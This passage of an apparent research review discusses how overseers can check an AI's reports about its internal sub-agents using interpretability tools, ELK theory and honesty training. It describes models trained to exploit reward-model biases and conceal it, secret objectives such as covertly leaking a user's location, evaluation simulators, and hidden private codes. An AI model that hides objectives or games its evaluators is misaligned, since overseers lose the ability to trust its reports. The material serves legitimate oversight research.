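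Translation can't explain the advantage that Li and colleagues also found on questions about removing words from the prompt, since the explaining model receives no vectors for those questions. Similar behaviour could account for this result, because a model that tends to respond like the target can use its own response as a guide.

It is also debatable whether these are self-reports at all. Li and colleagues keep the original model fixed and train a copy to explain it, so the explainer is no longer quite the same model as its target. They acknowledge this and argue that explaining the original is more useful. An overseer may not mind where an accurate explanation comes from. But to ask about a feature, someone must first find its vector, and nobody knows which vector, if any, corresponds to a part that wants C. (Separate tools that translate activations into words face a similar problem.)

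### From one concept to several sub-agents

Concept injection can make a network represent a concept such as bread, but it doesn't give any part of the network a goal of getting bread. A model that reported every injected concept perfectly might therefore still be unable to tell a goal from a concept it represents only briefly.

A permanent sub-agent may also be harder to detect than an injected concept. The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found responds to departures from the model's usual state. If a sub-agent that pursues C has been there since training, its activity is part of that usual state, and the model has no earlier state without it for comparison. An assistant might therefore never notice a sub-agent that influences all its decisions, even if it can notice an injected concept within one sentence.

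The overseer also wants to know how many sub-agents there are, what goal each has and how much weight it carries. None of these experiments requires a model to count several goals or compare their influence. If a model had three parts and a 20% chance of identifying each one correctly, independently of the others, it would get all three right less than 1% of the time. The model would also have to name each part's goal, and in concept injection, models do worst at naming the injected concept.

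A closer test would use a model in which researchers had planted two goals with known weights. They would ask it how many goals it had and what they were, then weaken one goal and check whether its report changed to match. They would also ask the same questions of a model that makes the same choices with a single goal, and of one whose prompt merely hints at an inner conflict. If all three models gave the same report of two competing parts, that report would not be evidence that the first model had detected its own goals, even though it would be true of that model.

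## Checking a report against the model's internals

An overseer who can open the network doesn't have to rely on the assistant's ability to introspect. The assistant's answer about C has consequences for the network that made the choice, and the overseer can test them in five steps:

1. Turn the report into a claim about a component. "A part of me wanted C" becomes "some component favoured C during the decision, and strengthening it makes C more likely".
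2. Find a candidate for that component, such as a direction in the activations or a group of attention heads.
3. Predict in numbers how changing the candidate would alter the choices, and write down which results would count against the report.
4. Change the candidate and measure the choices again.
5. Make a control intervention of the same size in the same place, for example by adding a random vector of equal length, and compare the results.

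The prediction has to come before the intervention because an overseer can afterwards fit some story about sub-agents to almost any result. The control is necessary because any large enough intervention may change what a network does.

The overseer can rerun the decision repeatedly, because feeding the saved text to the same network reproduces the activations, apart from small rounding differences.

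### What removing a sub-agent should do

Suppose the assistant chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and reports that it is the earlier pool of two equally weighted sub-agents, the first leaning towards A and the second towards C. The overseer finds a candidate for the second sub-agent and removes it. If the first sub-agent then takes the full weight, the assistant's probabilities should change to that sub-agent's own, which are 0.714 for A, 0.214 for B and 0.071 for C.

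To see how many choices the overseer needs, let $P$ be the original probabilities and $Q$ the predicted ones. If the prediction is right, each sampled choice adds on average

$$D=\sum_o Q(o)\ln\frac{Q(o)}{P(o)}$$

to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. Here $D$ is about 0.109. Odds of 100 to 1 have a logarithm of 4.61, so about 42 choices give expected evidence of 100 to 1 against no change.

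But the first sub-agent may keep only its old weight of one half. In that case the new probabilities are the square roots of its own, rescaled, and they differ much less from the original ones:

| After removing the second sub-agent | A | B | C | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first takes the full weight | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.071 | About 42 |
| The first keeps half weight | 0.536 | 0.294 | 0.170 | About 1,200 |

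The half-weight case is arguably the more natural one for a transformer, because deleting one component's output from the running total doesn't scale up the others. (Transformers do rescale the total at several points, so the real result could fall in between.)

The report has to state how the parts combine as well as each part's utilities. Otherwise, an overseer who removes one part, samples 42 choices and sees no clear change might reject a true report. Under some rules, removing the part that loses doesn't change the assistant's choices. For example, if the assistant always takes the option with the highest total utility, and its two parts assign options A, B and C utilities of (4, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 2), it chooses A with or without the second part.

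If the assistant states its choice in a single token, the overseer can read the exact probability of each option from the network's output instead of sampling. Sampling is necessary when the choice follows a chain of thought that differs from run to run.

Even a clear change can have another cause. Suppose the candidate has no preferences and only makes the assistant less decisive. Removing it would then sharpen the probabilities. Raising each original probability to the power 2.5 and rescaling gives 0.725, 0.202 and 0.073. These values are so close to the full-weight prediction that the overseer would need about 10,000 choices to tell the two apart.

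Strengthening the candidate is more informative. If the first sub-agent stays at half weight, the pool predicts:

| Strength of the second sub-agent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.536 | 0.294 | 0.170 |
| Normal | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Twice normal | 0.462 | 0.304 | 0.234 |
| Four times normal | 0.385 | 0.304 | 0.312 |

At four times its normal strength, C overtakes B. A loss of decisiveness alone can't cause this, because it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

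The overseer can use the same experiment to distinguish between reports that fit the assistant's choices equally well. If the outvoted sub-agent wants C, each increase in its strength by the normal amount should multiply the odds of C against A by 1.26 and the odds of C against B by 1.15. If it wants B, as in the rival pool described earlier, the same increase would lower the odds of C against A by about 11%. The overseer can tell from the measured factors which option the sub-agent favours, but still can't separate how strongly it wants C from how much weight it has.

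An overseer who tests many candidate components needs stronger evidence. A component that does nothing will reach odds of 100 to 1 by luck at most 1% of the time, but testing 1,000 such components could still produce ten false discoveries. The overseer should therefore retest any successful candidate on new choices.

### A trial on a small network

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, applied a similar procedure to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety wrote down his hypotheses first and then used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one sentence into a run on another that differs only in its names. Copying the output of a single attention head fully restored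 the model's preference for the right name.

He also trained a sparse autoencoder and found features that were strongly active for particular names. Removing one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name, as expected. But when he removed fifteen at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of the prompts. Those fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, whereas the whole autoencoder accounted for 99.7%. More selective features also tended to have less effect on the answer (correlation −0.56).

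Rewording the prompts considerably weakened the features' effects, even where the features stayed active on the same names, but the attention head kept nearly all its effect. If similar results hold for larger models, a feature that matters in the assistant's original decision may not matter when the prompt is worded differently. A failed ablation is also hard to interpret, since the part may not exist or the overseer may have removed only a fraction of it.

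### Tools for finding a candidate

Four tools can suggest where to intervene. They differ in what researchers train them on and in what the training punishes:

| Tool | Training material | Output | Error in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations with a label for one property | A score for that property | A wrong label |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations without labels | A short list of active features | A poor reconstruction, or too many active features |
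| Activation oracle | Activations with questions and known answers | An answer in words | An answer that differs from the known one |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations without labels, after a start on written summaries | A description in words | A poor reconstruction of the activation from the description |

None of these errors involves describing a sub-agent that doesn't exist. To train a probe to detect outvoted parts, researchers would need activations from decisions where they know whether a part was outvoted, and so far they would have to plant such parts themselves. A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels, but someone then has to identify which of its features, if any, belong to a part that wants C.

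### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the target model's activations at the placeholders. If $h$ is the oracle's own activation there and $v$ is the one it has to read, the new activation is

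$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The fraction rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, which lets one oracle read activations of different sizes but discards the original length of $v$. The oracle can therefore detect the proportions in which an activation mixes several things, but not the activation's overall size.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. This third kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

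The tests used models with secrets that didn't appear in the text. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word that it was trained never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle's training had included no activations from models with planted secrets, so some of its skill carried over to a new kind of question.

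For the assistant, an overseer could record the activations at the moment of choice and ask the oracle which options the network was weighing. Asking directly whether some part wanted C is riskier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that an oracle can use cues in a question to invent an answer. When they reworded a question, the scores of the oracles they had trained changed by as much as ten percentage points.

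*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce such inventions, along with answers too vague to prove wrong. To improve the training questions, another model splits a target model's chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second half. The question should be hard to answer from the first half's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Reading several layers, training on text that the target model had written and injecting the activations more strongly raised it further to 0.435. Answers became more specific, and the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. That score had dropped early on, because an oracle that makes more specific claims has more chances to be wrong.

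Bauer and colleagues consider the gains marginal in ability but substantial in usability. Even with extra training on narrow tasks, the oracle did not beat simple probes, so an overseer with good labels may not need one.

Some oracles answer "No" to almost any question, so an overseer should compare the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" across decisions instead of accepting the answer alone. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle was right only half the time, but these probabilities separated flattering from non-flattering cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

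Asking an oracle the same question several times also helps. On the secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were right. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. This discarded four-fifths of the items, but 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. Nobody knows whether agreement would indicate accuracy as reliably for questions about inner conflict, where an oracle might repeatedly draw on the same familiar idea.

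### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2$$

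over many activations and descriptions. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Before reinforcement learning, the verbalizer and reconstructor are trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Training on summaries also keeps the descriptions readable. Without it, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

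Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions of a model's activations to test whether the descriptions capture what affects its output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

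Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the added vector may simply have encouraged the model to write it. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions imply that even numbers earn a reward, and it nearly always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. This is close to the full check described above, including the control. However, the model's behaviour in this test depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

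An overseer could use the same method on the assistant. If a description of the moment of choice mentions an attraction to C, the overseer could change C to B in the description, steer the assistant with the difference, and check whether it becomes more likely to choose B and less likely to choose C.

When nobody can observe a belief, researchers can change the circumstances that should affect it and check whether the descriptions change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to find out whether descriptions reveal that Claude suspects a test. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from the idea of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to seem more realistic. Signs of suspicion generally rose and fell as expected, even where Claude never voiced it. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark but on less than 1% of real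 conversations. These rates don't measure how strongly Claude believes it is in a test, because the researchers counted a transcript if any one of 50 descriptions showed a sign. An overseer could similarly make C more or less attractive and see whether descriptions of a pull towards C follow. However, a rise would also fit a network that only represents how attractive C is.

### Auditing a model with a planted motive

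The auditing game with the chocolate recipes is the closest case to a hidden sub-agent. Researchers trained the audited model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

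In a typical success, the auditor prompted the model to show one of the habits and read the descriptions across the answer. Some described the habit as a known reward-model bias, usually at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Sparse autoencoders had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. The descriptions helped the auditor connect a habit with the motive but didn't help it find many more habits.

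The descriptions also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned individual biases. So if a description of the assistant's activations shows no sign of a part that wants C, the overseer may just have read the wrong layer.

It also isn't clear how much of the information came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. That didn't matter in the audit, because the motive was real whether the information came from the activations or the verbalizer's weights. But an overseer who asks what influenced one decision needs information from that decision's activations, and a verbalizer could instead give general information about the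 assistant from its weights.

### Answers that come from the input text

A tool can also give the right answer without detecting anything about the network's reasoning. It can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text, which Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. If the task description made C sound tempting, an oracle could recover that description and reply that something in the assistant was drawn to C.

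In an experiment in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. The autoencoder it was compared with, which read 12 consecutive activations, reached about 0.8 and often copied long stretches of the text. A high FVE therefore doesn't show that a description contains anything beyond the input.

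In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make recovering the text an explicit step. Their first model reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. Anyone can read the reconstruction to see where an answer came from. They also train the first model on pairs of its own attempts, to prefer those that preserve the gist, the details and any names and numbers. The method beat the strongest earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about gist and up to 9.3 on questions about detail.

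This makes the readout easier to inspect, though the best versions produced many repetitive texts. Zhao and colleagues reward their model for recovering what the original text contained, but the overseer is looking for something that may not be in that text. Even a perfect reconstruction of the assistant's instructions would not show whether part of the assistant wanted C.

Bazzani and Mossing provide better evidence that descriptions can add information. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when given an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when given the document. The activations apparently held information that the model didn't use when asked directly.

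### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders also produce false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model compared each assertion in their descriptions with the source text and found between 76% and 93% of the assertions unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart, but the description gave three different invented names.

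Another judge, given only these same descriptions, still picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time and identified properties such as topic or tense 79% to 86% of the time. So a description can convey the subject well while getting most of its details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

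Both studies check whether the text supports a claim. Even a true statement about the assistant's inner conflict would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention that conflict, so these rates don't measure how often claims about internal states are wrong. They do support Anthropic's advice against trusting individual claims without other evidence.

More training may not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, invented details and writing faults increased together with the FVE, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96. They then changed the reconstructor's task. Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. It kept most of the usefulness and made fewer unsupported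 assertions:

| Target model | Ordinary training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

That is a clear improvement, but most assertions remain unsupported.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims more directly, by having a judge reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Using the judge only in a short final phase of 50 rounds made the claims more accurate without much loss elsewhere. They also let the verbalizer read many layers and a weighted mixture of earlier positions. Together, these changes improved results on most of their tests.

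Results didn't clearly improve on a test that resembles the overseer's question. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a description whether the square had caused the error. The researchers knew the answer because they had also run the question without the misleading square. Neither the new design nor training beyond the first 100 rounds made much difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found that several tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how prompt edits would change a model's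 behaviour.

The assistant's claim about C is partly of this kind, so even an overseer with an excellent description may have to intervene to confirm it.

### Good reconstructions from false claims

The reconstruction score applies to a whole description, so a false claim doesn't lower the score if the reconstructor ignores it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing one claim at a time and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. On a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

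The reconstruction can also depend on a claim that is false. In small artificial worlds where Dingeto knew every fact, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, as if two colleagues had agreed that "mirror" would stand for "lamp". An outsider who read such a message would learn something false. Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately exposed the codes. The share of coded claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

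An overseer could try both tests on a description that mentions a pull towards C. If changing C to B doesn't worsen the reconstruction, even with an independent reconstructor, the description gives little reason to look for such a pull. These tests take less work than steering the assistant, so the overseer could run them first.

Dingeto's proposed method, RECAP, changes the model being examined instead of the tool that examines it. It adds small linear readers during training and rewards the model for keeping chosen content easy to read from its activations. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, a separately trained probe ranked true claims about that content above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a model without this training. RECAP made the model only slightly worse at predicting text.

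The probe also withstood an attack in which an adversary edited descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits reduced the penalty for the lies by about 87%, but the probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.95, while the probe for the ordinary model did no better than chance. The verbalizer remained much less reliable than the probe, stating the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time.

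This method requires trainers to know the right labels. They know which words a text contains, but not which parts of the assistant lost a vote. RECAP might work for sub-agents that researchers have planted, and the researchers could then test whether the resulting probe also detects conflicts they didn't plant.

### A readable state need not be a sub-agent

Even if every tool finds "attracted to C" in the assistant's activations, the network might only be predicting what a user would like, or modelling a mistake to avoid. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) discusses a similar problem with beliefs and sets out four criteria for a belief representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. According to the paper, many structures inside a model are probably coherent without being beliefs. The standard for a sub-agent should be higher, because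 a model can have a belief about C without having a goal that involves C.

The activations may also fit several accounts of the parts. Suppose two numbers, (3, 1), describe the assistant's state when it chooses. One account is that a part pulls towards A with strength 3 and another pulls towards C with strength 1:

$$(3,1)=3\,(1,0)+1\,(0,1)$$

Another is that the assistant has a general urge to act, with strength 2, and a single preference for A over C, with strength 1:

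$$(3,1)=2\,(1,1)+1\,(1,-1)$$

Both accounts reconstruct the activation perfectly, but only the first contains a part that wants C.

A sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty on the total strength of the directions it uses, so it would favour the account with the smaller total. If all four directions have length one, the strengths add up to 4 in the first account and about 4.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. For the activation (2, 2), the totals are 4 and about 2.83, so it favours the second. Which directions the autoencoder learns therefore depends on which activations are common in its training data, and the network itself may not use those directions.

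Natural language autoencoders have a similar gap. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities but doesn't improve the best single guess, because left and right average to zero. Ordinary reconstruction therefore doesn't reward the description, even though it is true. A description that correctly ruled out one arrangement of sub-agents could go unrewarded for the same reason. Flow-NLA would reward the description in the example, but this still wouldn't identify which remaining possibility is real.

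Intervening once doesn't settle the matter either. If the overseer sets the second number to zero, the state becomes (3, 0). In the first account, the part that wanted C has gone. In the second, the urge to act and the preference for A both have strength 1.5. Since both accounts describe the same activation in the same network, they predict the same choice. The overseer has to test what else a sub-agent would do:

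- **In new tasks.** The overseer renames the options and offers C in unrelated tasks. Strengthening a part that wants C should make the same outcome more likely under its new name.
- **With the usual route closed.** The overseer removes the tool that the assistant normally uses to do C. Strengthening the part should then favour other ways of bringing C about.
- **On questions about C.** After removing the part, the overseer asks what C involves and what would follow from it. The assistant should answer as well as before. If it can't, the overseer has removed knowledge of C and not just a desire for it.
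- **Together with its rival.** The overseer changes the two supposed parts separately and then together. In a logarithmic pool, their effects on the logarithm of the odds between two options should add up.

Each test needs its own control with a random disturbance of equal size, because a random disturbance could also spoil the assistant's answers about C or change how it uses its tools.

A component that passes only the first test might be a general association between C and success. If it also finds new routes to C, the evidence for a goal is much stronger. The last test helps rule out a division that exists only in how we describe the model, such as the two ways of splitting (3, 1). However, two influences can add up even if neither is an agent.

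A positive result would be stronger evidence than a negative one. If a candidate passes all four tests and changes the assistant's choices by the predicted amounts, the report has substantial support. If it fails, the overseer may have picked the wrong component, read the wrong layer or found only part of the sub-agent. To judge how strongly a failure counts against the report, the overseer would need to know how often the same search finds sub-agents of similar strength that researchers have planted. If it finds nine out of ten, a failed search lowers the probability of a sub-agent from 50% to about 9%, assuming the search never produces false positives. If it finds one in ten, the probability falls only to about 47%.

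## Training models to report honestly

If a search of the network fails, the overseer can still try to train the assistant to answer honestly. Trainers would reward accurate answers about the assistant's parts when they know the truth, and hope the habit carries over to cases where they don't. This is a case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a system to report what it believes about facts its trainers cannot observe.

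### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI carries out the series whose forecast people like best. Some series would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the forecast would still look good. But the predictor must have represented the theft in some form, because it needed that information to predict what the camera would show.

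To extract this information, trainers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple break-ins that people can follow. They want a direct translator, which translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. They might instead get a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. As long as people judge every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and score equally. They differ only when a theft is too clever for people to notice, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. If people make mistakes during training, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them.

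In the assistant's case, the transcript corresponds to the video and the outvoted part to the diamond. But the overseer is in a worse position than the diamond's owner. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to plain facts about the outside world and set aside questions about what an AI is trying to do. One sign they give that a system knows a fact is that the fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. A missing diamond has many such effects, but an outvoted part may have none on the assistant's choices, so it's less clear that the assistant knows anything that training could get it to report.

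### A theorem about good marks

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes this worry as a theorem. It replaces the human simulator with an evaluation simulator, a reporter that gives the answer its evaluator would mark as correct, whether or not the reporter believes it. The evaluator may be a person or some other mechanism. An honest answer is the one the agent itself considers most probable.

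The paper's example is an agent that judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples and gets every label right. The agent could score perfectly in training by learning to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These two predictions would differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem has four premises:

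1. The reward follows the evaluator's best guess, so an answer earns 1 if it matches that guess and 0 otherwise.
2. The evaluator's best guess is right throughout training.
3. It is wrong in at least one situation outside training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. In other words, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these premises, training may produce an evaluation simulator, which aims to match the evaluator, instead of an honest agent, which aims to tell the truth. In the proof, the evaluator is always right during training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. An indifferent strategy might therefore produce the evaluation simulator. Where the evaluator errs, that agent will give the wrong answer that the evaluator would accept.

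The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it would still hold if training produced honest agents nearly every time. Its conclusion also follows quite directly from the fourth premise, because a strategy that developers know to favour honest agents isn't indifferent. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. But a training process whose rewards depend only on behaviour could still have a built-in leaning towards honest agents, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The theorem is perhaps most useful as a requirement that anyone proposing a training method explain why it would favour honesty over an equally successful imitation of the evaluator.

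### When the evaluator makes mistakes

A companion result drops the assumption that the evaluator is right throughout training. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent can see that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

Suppose an overseer grades an assistant's reports on 100 episodes, and the assistant knows what its sub-agents want. The overseer always concludes that a sub-agent wanted C if the task description made C sound tempting, and this is wrong in ten episodes. An honest assistant scores 90. An assistant that has learned to apply the overseer's rule scores 100, so training rewards applying the rule over reporting honestly. Now suppose instead that each of the overseer's labels has a 10% chance of being wrong, at random. An honest assistant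 still averages 90, and no other strategy averages more, because the errors are unpredictable. An overseer who makes random errors may therefore do less damage than one who consistently applies a mistaken rule.

The paper's more hopeful result is that, in suitable environments, an agent's best guess will be true if the agent is capable enough and its information settles the question. Its honest answer will then also be the true one. Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even in an agent that is sometimes wrong. The paper gives the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen and earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review later confirms. He does best by calling what he believes, even though the linesmen sometimes mislead him. An overseer checking reports about sub-agents has no equivalent of the video review.

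### When the hidden fact is inside the reporter

The paper doesn't discuss sub-agents, so applying its argument to them is an extension. One can treat the assistant's parts as a fact that is fixed before the overseer asks about them. The overseer could train on cases with a known answer, such as separately run helpers with complete logs or parts that researchers have planted. The overseer's guesses would then be right in training and sometimes wrong elsewhere, as the theorem requires. An evaluation simulator would output "part of me wanted C" whenever the transcript would lead the overseer to believe it.

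The extension is imperfect because training the report also changes the network it describes. Rewarding the assistant for admitting that a part wanted C might strengthen that part or remove it. The result about learnable mistakes assumes that the agent's answers don't affect anything else that matters for its reward, which might not hold here. The main theorem doesn't depend on that assumption, but both results assume that the trainers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. If nothing in the network corresponds to "a part that wanted C", it isn't clear what an honest answer would be, and the paper leaves this question open.

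Training offers one way around the earlier argument that payment can't separate two choice-equivalent assistants. Payment schemes take a reporter's goals as given, whereas ELK, as the paper points out, aims to shape those goals so that the system answers honestly even when nobody rewards it.

### Simple remedies and their counterexamples

The theorem doesn't rule out training that favours honest agents for some reason other than their marks, or methods that use the network's internals. The paper suggests using interpretability tools to provide feedback. But better tools don't automatically remove the problem. If an overseer with an activation oracle is right throughout training but wrong in some case outside it, an indifferent strategy could still produce an assistant that predicts what that overseer will conclude.

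Christiano and colleagues looked for remedies by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a conceivable system on which it would fail. Their organisation then invited others to join in. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, but most proposals explored ideas it had already considered. Here are some of the remedies from both documents:

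| Remedy | Why it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Let the person who planned a theft label the video | The planner knows things that a viewer would miss | The reporter simulates an ideal viewer who checks everything a person could think of |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A human simulator needs a whole model of how people think | Translating a very large predictor may be more complicated still |
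| Penalise computation | A translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | With a very large predictor, translation may take longer than simulating a person |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | A simulator's answer jumps when a theft becomes just too fast to see | A small internal change can have a large meaning, like adding "not" to a sentence |
| Reward answers that differ between situations that look the same | A human simulator can't tell them apart | The reporter uses the internal state as a random seed to pick a story that fits |
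| Reward answers that help another AI reconstruct the predictor's state | True answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in its choice of words |

The random-seed counterexample is the closest to the assistant's case, since choice-equivalent assistants look the same to the overseer. A reporter rewarded for giving different answers about them could learn to say "a part wanted C" for some patterns of activations and "a part wanted B" for others, regardless of what the parts wanted. Its reports would be arbitrary even though they depended causally on the internal state, as Lindsey's grounding criterion requires. Such a code resembles the private codes that Dingeto found in descriptions of activations.

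A remedy that fails on one of these counterexamples might still work well on every model that exists, because a counterexample can be any system one can reasonably imagine. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that even plain training on easy questions would produce a direct translator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in the worst case.

### Training on small mistakes

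Experiments on current models are more encouraging. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes on school-level questions and found that it then also admitted to secret objectives. They call this method self-report fine-tuning and used 385 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Each answer became a training example, for 770 in total, in which the model gave that answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly.

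They then tested the model on four long tasks, each with an ordinary job and a secret one. In one task, the model had to book flights for visitors to a conference while secretly choosing only American Airlines, however expensive. In another, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Its instructions were to keep the secret objective confidential.

When the experimenters asked directly about a hidden objective, ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and when it had no hidden objective, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of admissions that are correct, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 before training. It revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the ordinary model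 revealed none. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story did not change how much it revealed.

Using GPT-4.1 makes the improvement look especially large. Claude Sonnet 4, without such training, disclosed up to 40% of the details. It disclosed all of them when the experimenters began its reply with words such as "My secret objective is", but this worked much less well once the model had a cover story.

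Li and colleagues also varied the training to find out why it works. In one variant, the conversations included the wrong answers, but they trained the model only on the admissions. It then revealed no details of its secret objectives, so it apparently has to learn to admit mistakes it made itself. In another variant, they chose questions so hard that GPT-4.1 always got them wrong and usually gave the same wrong answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained it to say, correctly, that this answer was false, but much of the benefit remained when they trained it to say the answer was true, as it believed.

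An overseer's theory about an assistant's sub-agents could easily be wrong, and so could the labels based on it. Even a correct label could contradict what the assistant believes. Grading the assistant's answers against such labels might teach it to say things it doesn't believe, which would weaken the habit of honesty that the training is supposed to build.

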